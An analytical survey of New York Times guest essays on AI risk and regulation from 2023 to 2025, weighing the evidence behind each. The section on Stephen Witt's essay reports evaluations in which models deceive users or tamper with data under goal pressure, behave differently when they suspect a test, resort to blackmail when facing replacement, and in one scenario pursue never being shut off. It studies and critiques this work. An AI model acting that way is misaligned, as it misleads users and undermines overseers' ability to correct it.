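# New York Times guest essays on AI risk and regulation, 2023 to 2025

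## What the guest essays were and what prompted them

The New York Times uses the term "guest essay" for an opinion article by someone who is not on its staff. From 2023 to 2025 it ran many about artificial intelligence. The writers included a linguist in his nineties, the chair of a federal agency and the chief executive of an AI company. They disagreed about whether AI could destroy humanity, how capable it was, how fast it was improving and who should regulate it.

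The Times printed its first Op-Ed page on September 21, 1970. The label meant only that the page was opposite the editorials. Kathleen Kingsbury, the paper's Opinion editor, replaced it with "guest essay" in April 2021. She wrote in *Why The New York Times Is Retiring the Term "Op-Ed"* that pages online aren't opposite each other, and that readers immediately understood the new term.

Editorials kept their name, and only they give the newspaper's own view. Columns come from staff writers with a regular place in the section. One example is Ezra Klein's *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (April 2023), which reported that people in the industry were desperate for regulation. In an interview, someone else chooses the questions, as Klein did when he talked with the historian Yuval Noah Harari for a podcast whose transcript the Times published in May 2026. Harari's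 guest essays are his own argument throughout, and the Times does not endorse them by printing them. Its guide for contributors, *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, says that guest essays often contradict the newsroom, the columnists and the editorials.

Editors invite some writers and choose others from the submissions, all of which a staff member reads. Most essays run between 800 and 1,200 words. Kingsbury acknowledged that the editors have a "thumb on our scale" for progress, fairness and shared humanity. The AI essays therefore show which arguments a handful of editors thought worth printing, and are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

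Contributors must give a source for every factual assertion, and the Times checks the assertions before publication. This catches wrong dates and misquoted studies but is much less useful for forecasts. A checker can confirm that a survey reported a 10 percent chance of human extinction, but not that the estimate is correct. The guide also tells writers to avoid conflicts of interest and even the appearance of one, which seems hard to reconcile with publishing essays on AI policy by people who run AI companies or invest in them. The Times instead states each author's occupation, which can alert readers to a possible conflict.

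The Times discourages guest essays that mainly respond to other Opinion pieces and sends such replies to the letters page. The AI essayists therefore seldom challenged one another by name and responded to events instead.

### The events the essays answered

The technology behind most of these events is the large language model, an AI system that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released one to the public as ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The first well-known attack on the technology in the Times was *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, which Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull published on March 8, 2023. Six days later OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that made the system discussed in the essay out of date.

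Chomsky and his co-authors also used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI about as capable and flexible as a human expert across most mental work, but they used it to mean machines that surpass human brains in speed and memory and also in insight, creativity and "every other distinctively human faculty." That is closer to what others call superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work. A reader could agree that AGI in their sense was distant and still expect AGI in the usual sense soon.

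GPT-4 prompted the next essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, which Harari, Harris and Raskin published on March 24. Like several of these essays, it circulates under more than one headline, and the print edition carried it as "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us." They opened with extinction risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The survey they cited had asked researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," so its figures are not estimates of extinction alone.

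Two open letters followed. The first, in late March, called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, and its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed the second, a one-sentence statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority." Unlike the first letter, it asked for no particular action, which may be why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it while their companies kept developing AI.

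Evgeny Morozov began *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) with both letters, then argued that the danger lay elsewhere. Other essayists that spring were more worried about market power. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer-protection agency), wrote *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* in May. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson followed in June with *Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse*.

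On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for national emergencies, to make AI companies test their systems for safety and share the results with the government before release. The requirement applied only to models above a very high computing threshold, which Columbia Journalism Review gave as a hundred septillion operations (10²⁶). Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and former Biden adviser, responded a week later with *In Regulating A.I., We May Be Doing Too Much. And Too Little*. Harari wrote another essay in September 2024, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, about chatbots that pass for people.

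President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Five days later the Times published *A.I. Will Empower Humanity* by the investor Reid Hoffman. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued against this provision in *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* (June 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on July 1.

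OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after two years of high expectations, and many users were disappointed. Within four weeks the Times ran two essays doubtful of the race to AGI: *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America*, by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his researcher Selina Xu, and *The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In October the journalist Stephen Witt took the opposite side in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*.

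The table lists these essays in order, along with one by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders that tried to map the whole dispute. The table is a selection, and the Times published other essays on the subject, including Schneier and Sanders's earlier *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (January 2023).

| Date | Author and occupation | Title | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar. 8, 2023 | Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, two linguists and a company's AI director | The False Promise of ChatGPT | Chatbots predict words but cannot explain anything, so they do not think |
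| Mar. 24, 2023 | Harari, Harris and Raskin, a historian and two founders of a technology nonprofit | You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill | AI that masters language could take control of human culture; slow its release |
| May 3, 2023 | Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission | We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How | Regulators must keep a few powerful firms from taking most of the benefit |
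| June 9, 2023 | Acemoglu and Johnson, economists at MIT | Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse | Control of AI by Microsoft and Google will harm the public |
| June 30, 2023 | Morozov, writer on technology | The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence | Firms selling AGI will subsidize their services, then make dependent users pay |
| Sept. 28, 2023 | Schneier and Sanders, a security technologist and a data scientist | The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power | The AI debate is a contest over power and resources |
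| Nov. 7, 2023 | Wu, law professor at Columbia | In Regulating A.I., We May Be Doing Too Much. And Too Little | Rules should target concrete harms such as deepfakes |
| Sept. 4, 2024 | Harari, historian | What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love? | Democracies should ban bots that pose as humans |
| Jan. 25, 2025 | Hoffman, investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | A.I. Will Empower Humanity | Personal AI will give people more control over their lives |
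| June 5, 2025 | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook | Congress should require transparency, not freeze state laws |
| Aug. 19, 2025 | Schmidt and Xu, former Google chief executive and a researcher in his office | Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America | US firms fixate on AGI while China puts existing AI to use |
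| Sept. 3, 2025 | Marcus, cognitive scientist | The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking | Larger models alone will not produce AGI |
| Oct. 10, 2025 | Witt, journalist | The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World | A destructive AI is now a practical possibility |

### Schneier and Sanders's three factions

Schneier and Sanders proposed grouping people in the AI debate by the words they use. They thought people who talk about AI "safety" belong to one camp, those who talk about "ethics" or "integrity" to another, and those who talk about security and competition to a third. They also looked for an interest behind each camp's choice of words.

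Schneier and Sanders called the safety camp doomsayers. Its best-known members were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and it wanted governments to treat AI as a threat to human existence. Schneier and Sanders thought the camp left unsaid that much of its influence came from a wealthy technology elite, part of which held to "long-termism," a view that gives great weight to the far future and could, if taken far enough, excuse sacrificing people alive now. They thought it also left unsaid that many of the researchers giving the warnings were still building the technology at full speed.

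The reformers, among them Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, wanted regulators to deal with harms that were already happening: biased policing and hiring software, surveillance, misinformation, and badly paid contractors doing traumatic work for OpenAI in Kenya. Schneier and Sanders wrote that they agreed with this group and called its concerns "well documented and urgent." They attributed hidden interests to the other two groups but not to this one, so this part of the essay does not support its headline.

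They were most critical of the warriors, who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China or to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals. They conceded that some warriors were sincere but said others were after money. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favored rules that start-ups would struggle to afford, while Schmidt warned lawmakers about China and invested in national security businesses. The essay's proposals were to limit corporate power, create a publicly run AI project to compete with the private ones, and require companies to be transparent while they develop their systems.

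The essay's weak point is its treatment of the doomsayers, as a reader who signed as Medo quickly pointed out in the comments under the copy on Schneier's blog. The essay assumes that any AI catastrophe is far off. But by then many forecasters had moved their predictions of human-level AI to within ten years, and someone who believes them can worry about catastrophe without any philosophy of the far future. Medo also complained that Musk's views on voting and birth rates, which the essay brings up, have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. That seems right, because a speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim but don't show whether it is true.

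Several of the later essays fit the scheme badly. Amodei warns about catastrophic risk, sells AI, worries about China and asks for the kind of transparency that Schneier and Sanders recommended, so he could go in any of the three categories. Harari wrote about extinction in 2023 and about fake humans on social media in 2024. Schneier and Sanders had quoted Hoffman among the warriors, as an investor resisting regulation, but his 2025 essay is mostly a hopeful one about ordinary users. The scheme has no category for optimists, or for Marcus, who doubts that the technology works as advertised and wants it regulated anyway. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, another guide to the factions, did warn that the groups were fluid. The main thing missing from the three-way split is how capable each writer thinks AI is, which was the subject of much of the disagreement in the Times.

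### Whether op-eds change minds

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two randomized experiments using five published op-eds, all arguing libertarian positions: against more spending on Amtrak, for a flat tax, for replacing the veterans' health system with vouchers, in defense of Wall Street, and in defense of climate skeptics. Only the veterans piece came from the Times. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that employed two of the three researchers, paid the participants.

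The first experiment enrolled 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each read one op-ed or none, then answered questions on all five topics, and again after ten and thirty days. The second drew 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals from a list of some 32,000 email addresses, left out the climate piece and followed up once. (Both totals are from a later list of *Errata*, which corrected small miscounts and changed none of the conclusions.)

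In the first experiment, readers moved toward the author's view on every topic. On a seven-point scale, the shift ranged from 0.43 points for the climate piece to 0.92 for the Wall Street piece. On broader sets of questions, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations among the online workers and 0.28 among the professionals. Where half of those who had read nothing agreed with the author, about 70 percent of the online readers and about 62 percent of the professionals did. Roughly half of the effect was gone after ten days, but in the online group most of the remainder lasted the month. Democrats moved in the same direction as Republicans, but less.

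The effect of the Times piece depended heavily on the audience. It shifted online readers by 0.77 points but professionals by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the broader measure showed a small effect on professionals.

Coppock and colleagues regard their figures as a likely upper bound because they gave participants an op-ed to read, while newspaper readers skip what bores or annoys them. They estimated that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2 percent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. The Times has far more subscribers than in 2014, when their circulation figures were collected, but ten times the readership would still move national opinion by only 0.2 points.

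None of the op-eds was about AI, so applying the results to the AI essays takes some guesswork. In 2023 most readers had thought less about AI than about taxes, which might have made them easier to persuade. But the experiments gave each person one side of one question, while a Times subscriber that spring could read Chomsky on why chatbots do not think and, sixteen days later, Harari on how they might take over civilization. The experiments also don't show whether Amodei's essay changed any votes in the Senate. They don't show who was right either, since the climate op-ed, which complained of "alarmist claims" about the climate, also moved its readers toward seeing climate change as less of a problem.

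## The case that AI could destroy or subdue humanity

Harari and colleagues began their March 2023 essay by asking readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone. They wrote that AI companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane. They wanted systems as powerful as GPT-4 to be treated with the same caution as medicines, which drug companies must test before selling.

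Most of the essay, though, is about control rather than extinction. The essay argues that people make law, money, religion and politics out of language, so a machine that masters language can alter all of them. People also learn about most of the world secondhand, through journalists, friends and art. If a nonhuman intelligence produced most of those stories, and was better than any person at exploiting human weaknesses, it could shut people inside an illusion without force. If it needed violence, it could get humans to "pull the trigger, just by telling us the right story." Harari and colleagues thought humans might no longer be running the US presidential race by 2028.

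They offered social media as evidence, calling it humanity's first contact with AI and a defeat. Its software only chose which posts people saw, yet they blamed it for polarization, damage to mental health and Americans' inability to agree on who had won elections. They argued that by the time everyone knew about the harm, too many institutions depended on the platforms for it to be undone. They wanted governments to act on language models before the same thing happened.

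They disputed the objection that China would win if the West slowed down, saying that letting uncontrolled AI loose in society could be the reason the West lost. That answer works only if haste harms a country more than restraint does, which they didn't argue. They asked for time to upgrade "19th-century institutions" but didn't name a law, a length of delay or anyone to enforce it. The open letter that soon followed at least specified six months.

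### The survey behind the airplane

The 10 percent comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2021 and received 738 responses, some of them partial. Harari and colleagues called these people "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies," which overstates their standing, since they needed only a paper at one of the conferences to be included.

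Most of the 738 respondents never saw the question that the essay paraphrased, because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. Two of these were about extinction or permanent disempowerment. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause such an outcome, and the median of 149 answers was 5 percent. The other asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, and the median of 162 answers was 10 percent. The essay's sentence is therefore true of the 162 people who answered the second question. A similar claim holds for a larger group that answered a vaguer question, 48 percent of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example. A quarter of that group gave the outcome no chance.

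The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. AI Impacts suggested that the difference arose either by chance, since different people answered the two questions, or because a specific story sounds more believable than a general one.

"Half said at least 10 percent" also gives readers less information than it seems to. If 101 researchers answer and the median is 10 percent, the average could be about 5 percent (50 say zero and 51 say 10) or about 55 percent (51 say 10 and 50 say 100). The actual averages in 2022 were 15.7 percent on the general question and 20.5 percent on the one about control. A passenger who trusts all the engineers equally should use the average, so the essay's number was, if anything, too low for its own comparison.

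However, the airplane comparison leaves out AI's potential benefits. Researchers in the same survey gave, on average, a 50 percent chance to good or extremely good long-run outcomes and 31 percent to bad or extremely bad ones.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, and the answers barely changed. The 1,321 people who answered the general question gave a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent, and the median on the control question was again 10 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further survey in 2024 whose results were not yet out. Later figures from other groups are poor substitutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an average of 50.5 percent before a Harvard event, but the respondents had chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers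 from 241 language models, which may reflect their training text more than the size of the danger.

The day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) criticized the airplane comparison in a Twitter thread. He wrote that estimates of flight safety rest on well-understood physics and plenty of data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers." He added that airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky, but AI experts gain when the public thinks their work is all-powerful.

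The charge of self-interest is weak against this sample. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. The complaint about made-up numbers is harder to answer. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, and it cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Its best reply is that every policy on AI, including leaving it alone, relies on some guess about the future. The 10 percent figure deserves little weight, but the worry doesn't depend on it. A passenger has no reason to feel safer after learning that the engineers have no theory of flight and can't agree on whether the plane will stay up.

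### Whether mastery of language is enough

Giansiracusa had a second objection, which seems to me the more interesting one because it is testable.

He argued that fluent language is not the same as power over people. Donald Trump could watch a crowd and learn which words moved it, but GPT-4 had no way to measure how its words affected anyone.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the experiments on opinion, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who could be a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world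 champions, had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

The models did this without the feedback that Giansiracusa thought they needed. They simply wrote more, with replies that averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In a separate experiment on giving to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of a £1 bonus and canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent, compared with a chat about something else.

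These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Harari and colleagues feared influence that people would not notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to testing that. The researchers assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another had a normal chatbot, and the third had a normal chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single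 open conversation shifted it by 21. Outside a study, users can stop using a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them, so the larger number probably overstates the danger.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that a superhuman persuader available to every campaign and intelligence agency should have had visible effects by now, but found no evidence of any. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

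AI can now out-argue expert humans in text, which is more than Giansiracusa expected of GPT-4, and people have not come under its control as a result. But in all these studies, the chatbot was only one of many influences on a person. Harari and colleagues imagined a culture in which machines wrote most of what anyone read, and an eight-week experiment can't show how such a culture would affect people.

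### Morozov's and Hoffman's alternatives

Morozov thought AI could do great damage without rebelling. He criticized "A.G.I.-ism," the belief that AGI is inevitable and that a safe version would benefit everyone. He thought it shared three biases with neoliberalism, the movement for markets and deregulation: trusting private firms over public bodies, helping people adapt to bad conditions instead of changing those conditions, and putting efficiency ahead of social concerns.

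His example of the bias toward private firms was Uber, which pitched itself to cities as a substitute for public transit while investors covered its losses, and then raised its prices. For adaptation he used a 2017 scheme that rewarded Chicago subway riders for avoiding rush hour, although the subway needed more money. For efficiency he imagined a university that quietly subsidizes a Renaissance history class with a handful of students because it values the subject. That value rarely appears in the reports from which an AI would learn about universities.

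Morozov's argument is strongest where it depends least on the technology. Companies could make public services dependent on the promise of AGI without ever building it, much as Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, harmed people with a machine that never worked. A perfectly obedient AGI would not help either if the people giving it orders wanted to run a hospital purely for profit. Both dangers would remain even if developers solved every technical safety problem.

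Walter Donway replied at Econlib, a free-market economics site, that Morozov had picked out a few recent disappointments and ignored what private enterprise had done for food, medicine and housing. He added that no company in a free market can force its technology on a public institution. His first point is fair, but in the second he overlooks dependence, since a city that has cut its bus routes can hardly refuse a higher price.

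Morozov conceded that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat," so his essay added a second worry without ruling out the first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, tried to rank the two. They argued that people using AI could cause any harm a rogue AI could, and much earlier, and that rules against rogue AI might strengthen the companies best placed to abuse the technology. They assumed that runaway AI was still a way off and needed a major scientific advance, so someone who expects it within a few years has less reason to accept the ranking.

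In January 2025, Reid Hoffman expected personal AI to give people more control over their lives. The best argument for this relies on the same ability that frightened Harari. A model that can produce dozens of relevant facts in a few minutes could give a tenant facing eviction the kind of advice that used to require a lawyer. Whether this ability helps or threatens users depends on who chooses the model's goal. Hackenburg and colleagues also think cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But they point out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models will argue, and their participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

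Expecting AI to help most people also doesn't answer the airplane analogy, because a person can consistently expect this and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster. Harari and colleagues had already granted that AI might help defeat cancer, but argued that the height of the "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses.

### Witt's evidence from evaluations

Witt (2025), in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, complained that the debate had stayed theoretical for a decade. He thought even the best-selling *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relied on philosophy and fables. So he interviewed people who run evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions) and came away more worried.

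His numbers on lying came from Marius Hobbhahn, the director of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. In one test, an AI advises the head of an invented company that has climate targets and a mandate to maximize profit. Hobbhahn said that 1 to 5 percent of the time, the AI tampers with the climate data to push the executive toward one of these goals. In another test, he told GPT-5 that a single goal was its only measure of success, and it deceived more than 20 percent of the time. The highest rate, almost 30 percent, came from a prerelease version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless or honest.

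Hobbhahn changed the conditions each time, so these rates don't form a trend. Deception was more common under pressure toward one goal, and a model without the later training deceived often. The rates don't measure how often a released model lies to ordinary users, and the essay doesn't give the number of trials for each figure.

Hobbhahn also found that models sometimes recognize a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. He read Witt a passage in which Claude, Anthropic's model, reasoned that its task looked like a test of ethical behavior. Witt mistakenly wrote that the technical term for behaving well under suspected observation is "sycophancy," which means telling users what they want to hear, such as praising a bad poem. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rates of deception will be too low.

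Witt's other main evidence was OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, which rated the biological risk as high. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a "precautionary approach." OpenAI could not rule the danger out, so it acted as if the danger were real. That is a sensible policy, but Witt treated it as near agreement that AI threatens life on Earth. He also wrote that an AI-designed pathogen was no longer hypothetical, because Stanford scientists had used AI to design a virus. Their virus was meant to attack *E. coli* bacteria, and designing one that kills people is a different task.

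The essay ends with a scenario in which someone gives a very capable AI the sole goal of never being switched off. Witt reasons that safety filters would not stop the request, since skilled attackers regularly get past them. The AI would lie roughly 20 percent of the time, and if it could carry out projects lasting weeks or months, it would find some way to succeed, whatever the consequences.

The first step is plausible. The second uses Hobbhahn's 20 percent figure, which came from a different situation and was not a rate of resisting shutdown. Anthropic's blackmail test, in which models faced replacement, would have been a closer match. The argument depends almost entirely on the last step, which has the least support. METR's measurements had shown that AI models could complete longer and longer software tasks, but this does not show that they could defeat people trying to stop them. Witt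 also did not explain why an AI that wanted to stay on would need to kill anyone. He concluded that AI "definitely could" wipe out humanity given a pathogen laboratory, the wrong safety guidelines and enough intelligence, but most of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions.

Hobbhahn's fear, which Witt reported earlier in the essay, follows more closely from the evidence. He worried that an experimental model inside a company could help build its successors and pass on values its makers don't share. This wouldn't require a malicious user or a way around a filter, and the near-30-percent figure came from an unreleased model of this kind. But the AI would still have to do much of the work of AI research and hide what it is doing from people who can read its reasoning.

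## The case that these systems do not think and that AGI is not near

The fears in Harari's and Witt's essays depend on AI being very capable now or soon. Chomsky and his co-authors believed language models lacked the main ingredient of thought and that more data would not supply it. Two and a half years later, Gary Marcus argued that making the models bigger had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

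### The falling apple and stubborn John

Chomsky and colleagues argued that a language model only describes and predicts, while thinking also requires explanation. They used the example of letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation gives a cause and also covers cases that nobody has observed. Any such object would fall because of gravity, and without gravity this one would not have fallen. Since a language model doesn't explain, they argued, it cannot tell the possible from the impossible and can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round.

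Chomsky and colleagues gave the example "John is too stubborn to talk to," which means that John is too stubborn for anyone to reason with. They thought a program might take it to mean that John refuses to talk to someone or other. "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate," which means that he ate something or other, and the program might wrongly apply the same pattern to "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill." They concluded that a program can't learn the correct explanation "just by marinating in big data."

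They wrote only that a program "may well" make this mistake and reported no test, although the essay includes a long conversation with ChatGPT. They also assumed the program would use an analogy that leads to the wrong reading. English text is full of phrases like "too heavy to lift" and "too hot to drink," and a program that generalized from those would interpret the sentence about John correctly, as today's chatbots do.

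A correct reading wouldn't satisfy Chomsky and colleagues, because it could still come from prediction. Mathematics is a harder test, since a proof establishes what could not be the case. Euclid, for example, proved in a few lines that there is no largest prime number, which a computer could never establish by listing primes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model helped settle long-standing mathematical problems.

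It is hard to see how a program "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" could contribute to that. OpenAI's word was "helped," so people may have supplied some of the main ideas. A defender of the essay might fairly object that some proofs show that a theorem is true without showing why. But even those proofs establish what could not be the case, which the essay said these programs can't state.

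### Languages no child could learn

The claim about impossible languages comes from Chomsky's theory of universal grammar, which holds that children are born with a system that limits the languages they can acquire. The theory is meant to explain how children learn a complicated grammar quickly after hearing little speech. For example, to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is," which belongs to the main clause, and say "Is the man who is tall happy?" A rule that moved the first "is" would be simpler to state, but human grammars use rules based on phrases rather than on counting words.

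Chomsky and colleagues wrote that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility," but their essay cited no experiment on this. If that is true, the models lack the limits that children have, and their success with English is little evidence of how a child learns it. If the models learn impossible languages less easily, a general-purpose learner might share some human preferences without anyone building in a grammar.

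In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested how well a language model learns impossible languages compared with English. They made these languages by altering about 100 million words of English text by rule. Some rules shuffled the words in each sentence, and others reversed part of it. The subtlest moved a marker that showed whether a verb was singular or plural to four words after the verb, so that a learner had to count. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, on each language and tracked how well it predicted new text. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible languages. It did worst on random shuffles, and its results on the counting languages were much closer to those on English.

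This is weaker evidence against "equal facility" than it first appears. Shuffling removes structure that any learner would use, so GPT-2's trouble with shuffled text doesn't suggest that it learns in an especially human way. The counting languages are a better test, but the linguist Tim Hunter describes a flaw in that test in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. The supposedly natural language put the marker right beside the verb, so the experiment compared a rule that places the marker zero words away with one that places it four words away, and neither rule depends on phrases.

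Later experiments went beyond English, with mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025), by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, tested 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 could mostly distinguish a real language from impossible versions of it, but it did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Imry Ziv and colleagues, used a wider set of languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version just as easily. Chomsky's claim therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2024, at least for GPT-2.

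It still doesn't follow that the models can't think. A person who could learn languages no one else can learn would not be less intelligent for it. The experiments matter more to Chomsky's reply to the success of language models, that performance is not an explanation. He wants to know why human languages take the forms they do, and how a child acquires one from what the essay calls "minuscule data." Building a program trained on hundreds of terabytes doesn't explain either, just as building a pocket calculator doesn't explain how children learn to add. This is a good defense of linguistics as a subject, but it doesn't support the essay's other claim, that the programs have "ineradicable defects" that limit what they can do.

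### The conversation about Mars

The essay's last argument was about morality. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or make it habitable for people, and ChatGPT summarized the arguments on both sides. When he asked for its own view, it replied that an AI has none. He then asked whether its moral indifference was immoral, and it replied that the people who design, train and use AI are responsible for keeping it in line with their principles. Chomsky and colleagues compared these replies to "the banality of evil," Hannah Arendt's phrase for the thoughtless obedience of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann.

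Their own essay contains a less sinister explanation. Shortly before the dialogue, they wrote that ChatGPT's programmers had "crudely restricted" it from contributing anything new to controversial discussions. They attributed the restriction to what happened in 2016, when internet trolls corrupted Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and it produced racist and misogynistic posts. If the programmers imposed the neutrality, it isn't evidence that the program could not take a side. ChatGPT's remarks about its own nature are also weak evidence, because training shaped them too. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues later tested took sides and argued for them more persuasively than champion debaters did.

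But Chomsky and colleagues also complained that an unrestricted program endorses "ethical and unethical decisions alike." A model that will argue for either side fits that description, as does a champion debater. A transcript can't show whether anything like a moral principle lies behind the words. If ChatGPT had firmly opposed terraforming Mars, that could also have been a product of training.

### Marcus, Schmidt and Xu on the pursuit of AGI

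Marcus (2025), in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, attacked scaling, the practice of improving AI by training larger models on more data with more computing power. He wrote that Altman, Amodei and many investors had put too much faith in the idea that scaling would eventually produce AGI. He called that idea a hypothesis based on past trends, not a law of nature.

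His main example was GPT-5, which failed some simple math questions, couldn't count reliably and still made things up, though less often than earlier models. He added that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and that Meta's very large Llama 4 had mostly disappointed people. He concluded that scaling had "lost steam" and that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote."

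The Grok comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the usual scaling laws predict diminishing returns, with each gain requiring a multiple of the previous computing power. A moderate improvement from 100 times the training could therefore be what the laws predict. To establish that scaling had failed, Marcus needed to show that Grok 4 performed worse than they predicted.

He wanted research money to go to designs inspired by the cognitive sciences. One such design would give AI a world model, an internal record of how things are and how they work, like the one a reader keeps of the characters in a novel. He blamed the lack of a world model for the illegal moves that language models make in chess. He also wanted developers to build in basic concepts such as time, space and causality instead of making a model learn everything from data. He favored neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural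 networks, the basis of today's language models, with older methods based on logic and algebra.

Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu had made a different argument against the pursuit of AGI two weeks earlier. They thought nobody knew how soon it would come, and worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public and causing companies to neglect uses for the AI they already had. They argued that China was less interested in surpassing humans and more interested in using existing AI. A country could neglect existing AI even if AGI were close, so their argument doesn't depend on Marcus being right. But the faster AI improves, the weaker the case for concentrating on this year's models, and the companies racing toward AGI also build the tools that everyone else uses.

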